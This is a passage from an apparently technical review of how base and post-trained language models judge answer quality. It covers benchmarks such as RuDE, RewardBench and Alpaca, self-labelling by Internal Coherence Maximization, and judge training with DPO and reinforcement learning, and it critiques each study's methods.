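| Requests | Fewest faults | More faults | Most faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions (AdvancedIF) | 53.2% (70.1%) | 69.0% (88.6%) | 74.8% (93.1%) |
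| Medical advice (HealthBench) | 50.2% (65.7%) | 56.3% (73.0%) | 65.2% (84.3%) |
| Creative writing (WritingBench) | 49.7% (55.5%) | 55.2% (65.9%) | 59.7% (73.1%) |
| Law and finance (PRBench) | 46.9% (48.9%) | 50.5% (55.2%) | 52.2% (64.6%) |

A large base model with two worked examples in its prompt can clearly tell a response with several faults from one without any. With a single fault, the average model does little better than guess. The single-fault result is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because the model apparently doesn't see the rubric. In the one test item that Li and colleagues print, a hospital pharmacist asks for the dose of an antibiotic, gentamicin, for an 85-year-old with poor kidney function. Both responses advise against the drug, recommend the same alternative and give the same fallback dose. The label favours the response that asks about local resistance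 patterns, although the other adds useful safety checks. An expert who hadn't seen the rubric might well choose the response with the safety checks.

Some scores are too far below chance to be explained by poor judgement. Qwen2.5-7B judged 33.3% of the one-fault AdvancedIF pairs correctly, whereas always answering "A" would score about 50% because the order of the options is random. In a side experiment with the best and worst of 32 ordinary responses, GPT-5 scored 27.1% and a base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored as low as 7.0%. Reversing the verdicts behind that 7.0% score would make 93% of them correct.

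Li and colleagues attribute the scores in the side experiment to surface differences between the responses, but they don't explain the low scores in the main experiment. A more likely reason is that outputs without a clear A or B counted as errors. If Qwen2.5-7B produced a usable letter for two thirds of the pairs and those letters were random, it would score about 33%. If so, RuDE underestimates how well the smaller base models judge, because it partly measures whether they produce a letter.

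It is also unclear whether the scores measure which response the model finds more likely or which one it picks when prompted to choose. The formula in the paper counts a pair as correct when the better response has the higher log-likelihood, but the prompt shows both responses at once and calls for a letter. The settings also allow up to 8,192 tokens of output, which would be pointless if the researchers only looked up probabilities. The difference matters because Li and colleagues' justification for the formula doesn't apply to a choice between two letters. They argue that a base model that already finds preferred responses more likely has less to change in preference training with DPO.

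They also swapped the two options, and average accuracy changed by only 0.6 points. They conclude that the models don't rely on position, but the swap can't show this because the better response was already option A about half the time. A model that always answered "A" would score about 50% both before and after the swap.

The main result is that base models' RuDE scores on AdvancedIF have a correlation of 0.91 with the benchmark scores of their instruct versions. In a small training experiment, RuDE also correctly predicted that Qwen3-4B would overtake the larger Qwen2.5-7B after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on medical questions. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did just as well on AdvancedIF, with a correlation of 0.93, but its correlation for medical advice was only 0.04, so RuDE is the more dependable predictor. However, RuDE doesn't measure how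 much post-training improves judgement, because the correlation would be just as high if post-training raised every model's accuracy by 20 points.

In an appendix that comes closer to that question, Li and colleagues tested two models before and after post-training, using pairs in which they had made the worse response by rewriting one passage of the better one. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 79.2% as a base model and 87.8% as an instruct model, and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 80.6% and 94.1%. The base models therefore scored roughly three quarters as far above chance as the instruct models did. The researchers discarded these pairs as too easy, since a rewritten passage often clashes with the text around it, and spotting a clash takes less judgement than finding a medical omission.

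### The same question for base and instruct models

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *IPO* (Implicit Preference Optimization). They showed a model a question and one response, with an instruction such as "Assess if the response is helpful and correct. Answer just Yes/No." and no worked examples. Each response's score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and the response with the higher score wins the pair. In one of their examples, a correct Fibonacci function scores 0.67 and a version with one wrong line scores 0.35.

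They tested six base models and their instruct versions on RewardBench, a collection of 23 sets of response pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the base model first. The base models' chat, code and safety figures are averages of the published results for individual sets, calculated with the method that reproduces the published instruct averages. Mathematics has only one set, so its figure is not an average.

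| Model | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7 / 64.4 | 50.5 / 52.8 | 23.5 / 88.1 | 59.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.3 / 62.1 | 61.6 / 67.2 | 98.2 / 98.2 | 52.2 / 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5 / 59.6 | 54.4 / 73.9 | 77.2 / 55.0 | 62.5 / 87.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.0 / 61.3 | 68.7 / 70.9 | 98.0 / 96.2 | 54.6 / 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.2 / 60.9 | 81.3 / 80.6 | 24.6 / 46.3 | 59.3 / 86.1 |
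| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8 / 78.3 | 85.8 / 83.1 | 68.5 / 56.2 | 85.1 / 93.2 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that instruct models consistently judge better than their base versions. This is usually true, but there are many exceptions. Across the 138 comparisons (six models on 23 sets), the instruct model was ahead in 104, the base model was ahead in 27, and seven were ties.

The gain from post-training varied by subject, averaging about 4 points on code, 11 on chat and 23 on safety across the six models. Both Qwen base models judged code slightly better than their instruct versions, so they evidently needed no post-training to recognise bugs when simply asked to. On chat, five of the six base models scored close to chance.

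The instruct models' gain on safety seems to come more from learning a new standard than from judging better. In four of the five safety sets, the better response is a refusal, and when to refuse is largely a convention that developers teach in post-training. The fifth set has requests that a model should answer. Better judgement should have raised scores on both kinds of set, but three of the six instruct models did worse than their base versions on the fifth. Mistral's score there fell from 72.4% to 63.2%, while its score on refusing offensive requests rose from 45% to 97%.

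The results in the mathematics column are weak evidence either way. Accuracies of 98% and 24% from base models of similar size suggest that the models picked up some superficial difference between the correct and incorrect solutions. Garg and colleagues also ran RM-Bench, the benchmark used to test the endogenous reward. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 48.2% and 46.4% on its mathematics problems, so they had no general ability to check solutions. RM-Bench was also harder for code. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 55.4%, its instruct version scored 57.3%, and even a trained reward model scored only 51.6%.

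Two design choices put the base models at a disadvantage. For each RewardBench category, the researchers chose the prompt that worked best for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on 50 pairs, and they included no worked examples. In the published version of the study, Garg and colleagues report that the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 77.7% to 58.4% when they gave it prompts meant for other categories. A prompt chosen for base models, or one or two worked examples, might have narrowed the gap on chat considerably.

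The method of collecting verdicts made an even larger difference. When the same Qwen model wrote out a score for each response, its accuracy was 49.8%, partly because it often gave both responses the same score. Base models were so bad at writing scores that Garg and colleagues left them out of that comparison.

### Labels that a base model gives itself

Wen and colleagues used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to have base models label their own training examples. ICM searches for labels using a score for the whole set. The self-evaluation study instead trained its model on GPT-5.4's scores.

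The first part of the score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

M(D) = Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all other labelled items in D)

Here D is the labelled set, x_i an item and y_i its label. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions. The full score is

U(D) = α · M(D) − I(D)

with α usually set between 20 and 50.

Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposite statements. The first pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the second is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. The rule against contradictions allows only one true statement in each pair, which leaves four ways to label the set. Two are mixed, such as favouring honesty but also hacking, and their labels predict each other badly. The other two each follow a single standard, one favouring honesty and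 correct code and the other favouring lying and hacking. The method can choose the good standard only because the model already has some idea of what "harmless" means.

Without the rule, labeling everything "True" would be a trivial solution, because each label would be easy to predict from the rest. When the researchers removed the rule, the search nearly always ended this way on comparisons of chat responses.

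Contradictions have little effect on the score itself, however. Suppose the other labels raise the model's probability for one label from 0.5 to 0.9. With α at 50, the score rises by 50 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 29 points, while a contradiction lowers it by only two. The algorithm therefore repairs contradictions in a separate step. It takes a contradictory pair, tries every consistent way of labelling it, and keeps the labelling with the highest score.

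A new label stays if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, it stays with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. A label that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of staying at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps.

The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on its own labels and compared it with copies trained on other labels. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and the 70B model for Alpaca and TruthfulQA. In Alpaca, the task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chat responses. TruthfulQA tests whether the model can tell true answers from popular misconceptions. The last column has single human annotations for Alpaca and golden labels for the other two tasks.

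| Accuracy | Plain prompt, no training | Own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Human or golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K solutions | 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |

These base models seem unable to judge when given only a plain prompt. But training on the model's own labels worked about as well as training on the benchmarks' correct answers on two tasks, and better than training on human labels on the third. Models trained this way also beat the official chat versions of Llama by a large margin, though the chat versions got only a plain prompt.

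The result on Alpaca is the most relevant to preference training. The lead over human labels is 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test pairs. The training labels came from one annotator each, while the test labels were majority votes of four. One person's choices contain mistakes and personal tastes that a majority vote removes, so the model could get this lead by being more consistent than a single annotator, without knowing better than people what is helpful.

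### From Llama to Claude

Wen and colleagues then tested the method on Anthropic's own training data. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and they trained one reward model on those labels and another on production-quality human labels. They used each reward model to train an assistant with reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes, and scored the results with Claude 4 Opus's production reward model.

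The two assistants scored the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on mathematics and code. A base model's judgments can therefore replace human comparisons in a full training run. However, the scores come from a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find the two assistants equally good.

Human labels looked better when the researchers tested the reward models directly. With 5,000 training pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was ahead on average. It reached 66% on two difficult parts of RewardBench, hard chat comparisons and mathematics, where most of the other reward models were close to chance.

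With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's own labels had been slightly better than the human ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues' summary of the first version of the work, likewise reports that a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. The stronger model gained more from human labels, although they should matter less as base models improve if they only bring out what a model already knows. Wen and colleagues still expect the balance to shift toward the models' own labels once models judge much better than people.

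### The poems about the sun

The method did no better than guessing in the test with poems about the sun, where exactly one poem in each pair contained the word "sun". The base version of Llama 70B could easily have spotted that poem if the request had mentioned the word.

This failure helps explain the success on Alpaca. The method can't discover an arbitrary standard, so it worked on chat responses only because the model's judgement of which response was "more helpful and harmless" was already close to the annotators'. Of the three views of where judgement comes from, this favours the view that pretraining supplies an ordinary, widely shared standard. A developer with an unusual standard, such as a company that wants short answers or wants its assistant to refuse legal questions, still has to supply that standard somehow.

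### One example with a random label

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues suspected that much simpler methods would work as well as ICM. They used the same datasets and similar settings, but tested each component of ICM without the search for mutually predictable labels.

On Alpaca, adding a single example with a random label to the prompt made Llama 3.1 70B significantly more accurate than it was with no example, and brought it within one percentage point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples. Because the label was random, the example can only have shown the model the format.

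Four examples with random labels also helped on the other tasks, by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA.

Another simple method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. Two rounds gave most of the benefit. According to a later Anthropic post, bootstrapped labels are often about as accurate as those from ICM. For Alpaca and GSM8K, even fine-tuning on the model's answers to a plain prompt, with contradictions removed, almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels.

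The elaborate search therefore seems to have been mostly unnecessary, and it was also hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 items. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were right, and other researchers had similar trouble. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search at its best point, but the method is meant to work without them.

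They also found a flaw in the original prompts, which ended with a space. Llama's tokens for words usually include the preceding space, so in ordinary text a space with its own token is more often followed by a number. The model continues "The capital of France is" with Paris, but if the prompt ends with an extra space, it continues with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved the results a little for plain prompts and more for prompts with random labels.

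So a formatting error partly caused the accuracies of 48% to 60% for plain prompts. Wen and colleagues argue that the models hadn't seen the benchmarks in pretraining, because a model that had memorized the answers should have scored above chance from the start. The formatting error weakens this argument, since a prompt that keeps a model from using its ability to judge could also keep it from using memorized answers.

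TruthfulQA also repeats each question with several answers, and the consistency rule for this dataset used information about which answers share the same correct label. If one answer is obviously false, the rule can determine the labels of others that the model is unsure about. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the accuracy of any method that uses the rule, including ICM, so Alpaca and GSM8K are the better evidence.

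### What 30,000 labels add

The simple methods fell behind golden labels when the training sets for Alpaca and GSM8K grew from about 2,000 items to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on golden labels then gained roughly 10 percentage points. Most of the unsupervised methods gained nothing, and some dropped to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size, so it is unknown whether it would have done better.

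Training the base model on 2,000 human judgements about helpfulness added almost nothing to what it could do when prompted, but training on 30,000 made it more accurate. This is the best evidence in these experiments that comparisons teach the model something. The test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so the model may have learned more about helpfulness or more about one group of annotators' habits. Testing it on comparisons from a different source would help to separate the two.

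The conditions also favoured elicitation. The training sets had about as many true as false items, each item had an objective label, and no other feature was more conspicuous than the relevant one. When the data also contains a conspicuous sycophancy feature, most methods lose over 10 points on GSM8K, according to Canavan and colleagues.

### Helpfulness and mathematical correctness

With a few examples in the prompt, a base model benefited more from correct labels when judging mathematics than when judging helpfulness, even though helpfulness depends on people's tastes. On Alpaca, the model scored at most one point higher with correct labels than with random ones. On GSM8K, it reached at most about 61% with random labels, but about 68% with 16 correctly labeled examples.

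One reason may be that "helpful and harmless" already describes well what the Alpaca annotators were looking for. The model has learned roughly what those words mean, and a few examples don't make them more precise. "Correct" is less specific than it seems, because the GSM8K labels took account of the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, and an example can show how strict to be. Bootstrapping also closed part of this gap, so some of what the correct labels supplied was a consistent standard that the model could have reached without them.

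The results on the two tasks can't be compared directly, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama judged the chat responses and the 8-billion-parameter one judged the mathematics. A small model makes more mistakes when it checks a calculation, and a good example can't fully make up for that. Running both tasks on both models would show how much of the difference comes from the subject.

The highest achievable accuracy also differs between tasks. People disagree about which chat response is better, so 68% on Alpaca may be close to the best that 2,000 labels can achieve, although the gain from 30,000 labels shows that higher accuracy is possible. A mathematical solution is right or wrong, so a perfect judge would score 100%. A base model can therefore match its human-trained counterpart on helpfulness when both are mediocre, and trail it on mathematics despite being right more often than on helpfulness.

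Prompted base models are still weakest at judging subtle differences in quality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% at judging whether an everyday action was clearly wrong, but only from 52% to 60% at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant. The second task is closer to comparing two decent answers, and it resembles the RuDE pairs with a single fault, on which most base models scored near chance. Human labels likewise gave Claude 4 Sonnet its clearest advantage on hard comparisons.

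The 11-point gap on chat between base and instruct models in the RewardBench comparison may have more to do with the prompt than with the models' ability to judge. Those base models got no examples, and on Alpaca a single example with a meaningless label helped nearly as much as correct examples did. Garg and colleagues' six pairs of models would be good ones to test this on. If one such example brought the base models level with their instruct versions on chat, post-training would have taught them little about judging chat responses beyond how to answer the question. If a gap remained, closing it would require better prompts or the training itself.

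## What training on preferences or verdicts adds

Ordinary preference training can improve a model's judging only as a by-product. Judge training, which rewards the model for verdicts that pick the right answer, improves judging much more.

### One model family at every stage

The most direct test of ordinary preference training would give the same judging prompt to one model after each training stage. Tülu 3 would suit this test because its developers released the model from each stage. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a standard judging benchmark. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested two model families across training stages as far as DPO, but only on pairs of stories.

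The closest substitute comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of these, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues trained each version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model into a reward model on the same roughly 350,000 comparisons. The table gives the best result for each version, in percent.

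| Starting model | Average | Mathematics | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| Tülu after supervised fine-tuning | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 60.6 |
| Tülu after DPO | 68.7 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 64.0 |
| Tülu after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |

"Ties" covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores all the right answers above every wrong one, without strongly favouring any one of them.

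Supervised fine-tuning raised the average by 3.3 points and DPO by 0.5, while reinforcement learning did not raise it. Even DPO's half point is doubtful, because when Malik and colleagues used each of their two sets of comparisons on its own, the DPO version did slightly worse than the supervised one (62.0% against 63.5%, and 66.0% against 66.7%). As the middle view predicts, the improvement came almost entirely from demonstrations rather than comparisons.

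However, the design may understate how useful DPO is. Malik and colleagues trained every reward model on comparisons after its starting model had finished post-training, and most of those comparisons came from the dataset used for Tülu's DPO stage. The supervised version therefore got much the same training later. The researchers also tuned the training settings mostly on the supervised version. Their result shows that DPO adds little beyond what reward training supplies, but it doesn't show how well each version would judge if prompted instead.

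Meta's instruct model starts from the same base model as Tülu, and its reward model scored 7.9 points above the base model's. The full Tülu recipe added only 3.8 points. The effect of post-training therefore depends a lot on the recipe, and results from one model family may not apply to others.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. *JudgeBench* already includes a comparison that keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the underlying model, and researchers could test the four Tülu versions the same way. They would read verdicts from the probabilities of the letters A and B, then repeat the test with a few worked examples in the prompt. If accuracy jumped after DPO and the examples didn't close the gap, that would support the view that preference training teaches models to judge. The experiment would also need a control, a copy trained further on the preferred answers alone, to show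 that the jump came from the comparisons.

### Learning from right and wrong verdicts

Judge training usually starts from an instruct model, so the fair comparison is with the same model given a good prompt. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison early on with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When prompted for an immediate verdict, the model picked the right answer in 52% of UltraFeedback pairs, hardly better than chance. Prompting it to reason first raised this to 68%.

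They then had the model write judgements of the training pairs, with reasoning, and sorted these by whether the verdict matched the label. DPO trained the model to prefer the judgements that matched to those that didn't. UltraInteract, the second training set, consists of mathematics, code and logic problems. All figures are percentages, based on the majority verdict of 32 attempts.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Prompted | Trained |
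|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 67.8 | 73.9 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| UltraInteract | New UltraInteract pairs | 68.8 | 90.2 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | 76.6 | 87.2 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, everything else | 78.0 | 75.0 |

The gain on unfamiliar reasoning problems is the most impressive here, because the model can't have got it by learning patterns specific to one dataset. The model did slightly worse on other subjects. On UltraFeedback, prompting the model to reason helped more than training did, adding 15.5 points, while DPO added another 6.

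Mahan and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of the model on its successful judgements alone. It scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the prompted model, whereas the DPO-trained model, which also learned from its mistakes, did improve. This suggests that DPO taught more than the format, since successful examples should have been enough to teach that.

Models trained without reasoning generalized much worse than those trained with it. An ordinary reward model reached about 94% on new UltraInteract pairs but fell below chance on the reasoning problems in RewardBench. A judge trained to give only the letter of the better answer scored 70.8% there, worse than the prompted model it started from. These models seem to have learned cues that identified correct answers in UltraInteract but misled them elsewhere.

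*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to judgements on a much larger scale, with 680,000 pairs. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote 20 judgements of each item, and existing labels determined which were right. Most pairs contained a written critique and a verdict, but 15% had only the verdict. Another 15% trained the model to reconstruct an answer from a judgement of it. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on seven sets of answer pairs.

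| | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, RewardBench's default wording | 53.2 | 48.2 | 65.5 |
| Prompted, best of three other wordings | 71.6 | 71.8 | 82.1 |
| Trained | 80.9 | 81.5 | 84.3 |

The trained 8B judge scores 28 points higher than the default prompt, but a better prompt closes 18 points of that gap without training. Prompts can also fail badly. With one of the other wordings, the 12B model scored 27.5% because it often didn't produce a verdict in the required form.

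Training raised the 70B model's score only about two points above its score with the best prompt. This model was also the teacher, so it was trained on its own judgements after they had been sorted using the labels. The trained 8B judge came close to the prompted 70B model but didn't pass it. Much of the small models' training may therefore have passed on what a larger model could already do with a good prompt. These results don't show whether the small models already had that ability before training.

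Learning from mistakes mattered here too. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the 8B judge's accuracy on pairs from 71.3% to 73.2%, and adding DPO raised it to 80.9%. Leaving out the short verdict-only examples lowered that to 76.3%. Wang and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in a long critique determine the verdict, so most of the training signal goes to the surrounding prose. The judge in *FairJudge*, however, gained more from supervised fine-tuning, though DPO and reinforcement learning generally improved it as well.

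Training has a different benefit when judges score single answers. Even for the 70B model, the correlation with the reference ratings rose from 0.67 to 0.76 after training. Uniform harshness or generosity doesn't affect a correlation, so the trained judge must have ranked answers more accurately across different questions. That requires a consistent standard, which a judge needs less when comparing two answers side by side.

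Some of this standard may be specific to particular datasets. The trained judges beat GPT-4o by their widest margins on PreferenceBench and FeedbackBench. These benchmarks come from work on other judges, whose training sets were similar to the ones Wang and colleagues used. But the training also helped with a new task, judging answers that have to agree with a supplied document. After both models were trained on 12,500 further examples of this task, the trained 8B judge scored 10 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

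### How to train a judge that reasons

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO need written judgements to learn from. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check the verdict. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way, with one pass through 100,000 answer pairs that GPT-4 had scored. The steps are as follows:

1. The model receives a question and two answers, with instructions to reason first and then give each answer a score from 1 to 10.
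2. It writes several judgements.
3. A program rewards each judgement by fixed rules. Correct formatting earns 1 point, and bad formatting costs up to 1. Ranking the answers as GPT-4 did earns 2 points, and any other ranking costs 1.5. Matching both of GPT-4's scores exactly earns another point, or 0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by no more than 2 in total. There is also a bonus of 0.2 for a correct ranking with a gap at least as wide as GPT-4's.
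4. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each judgement's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Judgements with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose GPT-4 scored the two answers 4 and 8, and the model produces three judgements. Scores of 4 and 8 earn 4.2 points, 3 and 9 earn 3.8, and 7 and 6 earn −0.5. The average is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.1. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives roughly 0.8, 0.6 and −1.4. The reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. If the reasoning improves, that is because better reasoning leads to better verdicts.

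Chen and colleagues compared the result with the prompted model and a copy fine-tuned on the same training set. The figures are percentages of agreement, with ties included.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4's verdicts | People's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 76.9 | 64.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 73.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 78.3 |

The gain is larger on PandaLM, the separate dataset that supplies the human verdicts. GPT-4, which labelled the student's training data, agreed with people only 66.5% of the time on PandaLM, less often than the student did. That is hard to explain if the student merely copied GPT-4. It fits better with the idea that the labels, though imperfect, pointed the student to a standard it could already partly apply. But GPT-4's figure comes from earlier work and may reflect a worse prompt.

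Learning when to declare a tie also accounts for part of the gain. About a tenth of the PandaLM pairs are ties. With ties excluded, agreement rose from 74.5% to 83.6%, a gain of 9 points instead of 14. The threshold for calling a tie is a convention, which a model can learn without getting better at finding faults.

Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps most where a judgement takes real reasoning. In the office-software category, supervised fine-tuning gained 15 points on the F1 measure and reinforcement learning added nothing. In entertainment, where more judgements were rated as requiring reasoning, supervised fine-tuning gained about 6 points and reinforcement learning another 4.5. The trend is based on only five categories, and a language model rated how much reasoning each judgement takes. In one of the two ratings they print, the model rates a judgement as easy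 on the mistaken grounds that x = 2 solves the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 (the left side is −20). Both answers being judged were wrong, and the human annotators rightly called them a tie.

A model can learn this kind of reasoning without another model's written judgements. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares judges that first imitate a stronger model with judges trained by reinforcement learning alone. The judges without a teacher did better on four of six benchmarks when scoring single answers and on three of six when comparing pairs. They still learned from the verdicts in labelled data, but the reasoning was their own.

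### Newer answers and new questions

A judge that has learned to recognise quality should remain useful when other models write the answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The same model wrote both solutions in a pair, one correct and one incorrect, so a judge couldn't simply favour one model's style. Some judges trained on solutions by older, weaker models and others on solutions by newer, stronger ones.

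A verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the right solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for Mistral-24B, trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO together.

| Pairs to be judged | Prompted | Trained on older solutions | Trained on newer solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older solutions, new questions | 40.8% | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| Newer solutions, new questions | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |
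| Newer solutions, training questions | 37.7% | 71.9% | 81.3% |

Most of the gain from training remains when the solutions come from newer models. On newer solutions, the judge trained on older ones scored 27 points higher than the prompted model. Retraining it on newer solutions added another 6 points, and the added gain ranged from 4 to 8 points across the three judges trained this way.

Singh and colleagues also measure how much a judge's accuracy falls when it moves from older to newer solutions, which is 6.2 points here. That number overstates how quickly judges go out of date, because the newer pairs are evidently harder. The prompted Mistral had no judge training that could become outdated, yet its accuracy still fell by 2.7 points. The two smaller prompted models fell by 3.0 and 4.7 points, about as much as their trained versions (3.2 and 3.5).

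With DPO, judges retrained from scratch were about 4 points better on newer solutions than old judges given some further training on them, for all three models. The paper's conclusion that retraining from scratch has little advantage is therefore too optimistic. However, the further training was short, roughly 1,000 steps compared with 2,800 for training from scratch, so a longer update might have closed the gap.

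New questions caused a larger drop than newer solutions. The Mistral judge trained on newer solutions scored 81.3% on new solutions to questions from its training set, and 71.1% on questions it hadn't seen. It had probably learned the answers to some of the training questions, so it could spot a wrong solution without following the argument. Training added knowledge of those answers, but they don't help with other questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, the drop was smaller, at 4.5 points.

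The prompted scores in this study are probably too low. The prompt calls for only a verdict, while the trained judges learned from GPT-4o's judgements, which include explanations. Mahan and colleagues gained over 15 points by prompting a model to reason first, and the same change might have closed much of the gap here.

### Format, standard and knowledge

Some of the apparent improvement in judgement from training is only an increase in the share of usable output. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies judges that supply the reward when another model trains on tasks without checkable answers. A strong "gold-standard" judge labels the data. Smaller judges learn to imitate its reasoning and verdicts, go through reinforcement learning, and then reward the other model, with the aim that it produces answers the gold-standard judge prefers.

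The reinforcement learning stage helped the judges mainly by fixing their format. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of their outputs were unusable, for instance because the text repeated itself or never stopped. Reinforcement learning cut this to under 1%. If a judge is right in 80% of its usable verdicts and every unusable output counts as an error, reducing the unusable share from 10% to 1% raises its accuracy from 72% to 79% with no change in judgement. This seven-point gain is as large as many of those reported for trained judges, and JudgeLRM's training also rewards correct formatting. Studies of trained judges should therefore report accuracy on usable verdicts separately.

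Format matters in practice, because a missing verdict is a missing reward. But success here means agreeing with the gold-standard judge, not with people.

One test suggests that judge training can add little to a large model's usefulness in training other models. Wang and colleagues had their trained 70B judge rewrite weak answers, then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer the new versions. The 8B model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval was 44.3%, compared with 43.6% when Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did the rewriting without judge training.

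Reward models can also learn a lot before they are trained on any preference labels. In one recent method, a reward model first learns to tell whether answers come from the same model or from different ones, then trains on preferences. Models differ in ability as well as style, so the first stage can teach the reward model to detect differences that matter for quality, though not which side of a difference people prefer. If the reward model then needs few preference labels to become accurate, the labels have mostly taught it which side people prefer. This would be evidence against the view that models learn about quality from preference comparisons, but it wouldn't show that next-token prediction alone is enough, since the method adds another training stage.

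Judge training seems to add more than format and a fixed standard. Mahan and colleagues' judge also improved on reasoning problems from another source, so the training seems to have taught it some skill at checking answers, or at least made that skill much more dependable. This is hard to call elicitation, because these judges learned from tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, more than the 30,000 labels that had already raised a base model's accuracy by 10 points.

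It is less clear whether large models still have much to learn from such training. The two-point gain at 70 billion parameters comes from a model trained on its own output, and Singh and colleagues' 24-billion-parameter judge gained at least as much as their 8-billion-parameter ones. When Spangher and colleagues predicted people's taste, replacing their instruct judge with others of 12 to 27 billion parameters changed the results by a few hundredths at most. Once a model can do the task at all, a better description of what to look for may help more than a better judge.

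## Whether the standard of quality can be written into a prompt

A prompt can convey a standard of quality by stating it, as a rubric does, or by using a word such as "better" and relying on what the model already associates with that word. If people can't put a standard into words and the model hasn't already learned it, instructions can't convey it, so the model has to learn it from examples or training.

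This argument gives preference training a role even if all knowledge of quality comes from pretraining. People who compare answers may apply a standard they couldn't describe, and their choices still convey it to the model. How much this matters depends on how much of people's taste is hard to describe. The poems about the sun don't help answer that, because that rule was easy to state.

### Three ways to predict what people prefer

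Spangher and colleagues measured this with 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements. They collected decisions that people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted, which answers an asker chose and which jokes readers upvoted. This gave them 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, and they built up to three predictors for each task:

- The first uses only programs, which check things like whether a code change passes its tests or how a story is divided into paragraphs.
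- The second adds written criteria. Language models studied labelled texts and proposed criteria that might explain the outcomes, and a prompted judge, usually Gemma 4 31B, scored every text on each one. A further model, fitted to the outcomes, combined the scores into a prediction.
- The third is Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the texts and their outcomes, so it can learn a standard that nobody has written down.

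The measure is again AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. The articulable share of a preference is

share = (AUC with programs and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the trained model − 0.5)

The share that the criteria captured was at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. These figures are for whole fields, based on the 28 tasks that have a trained model. Results on single tasks can be worse, and the criteria missed 28% on one coding task and 26% on one mathematics task.

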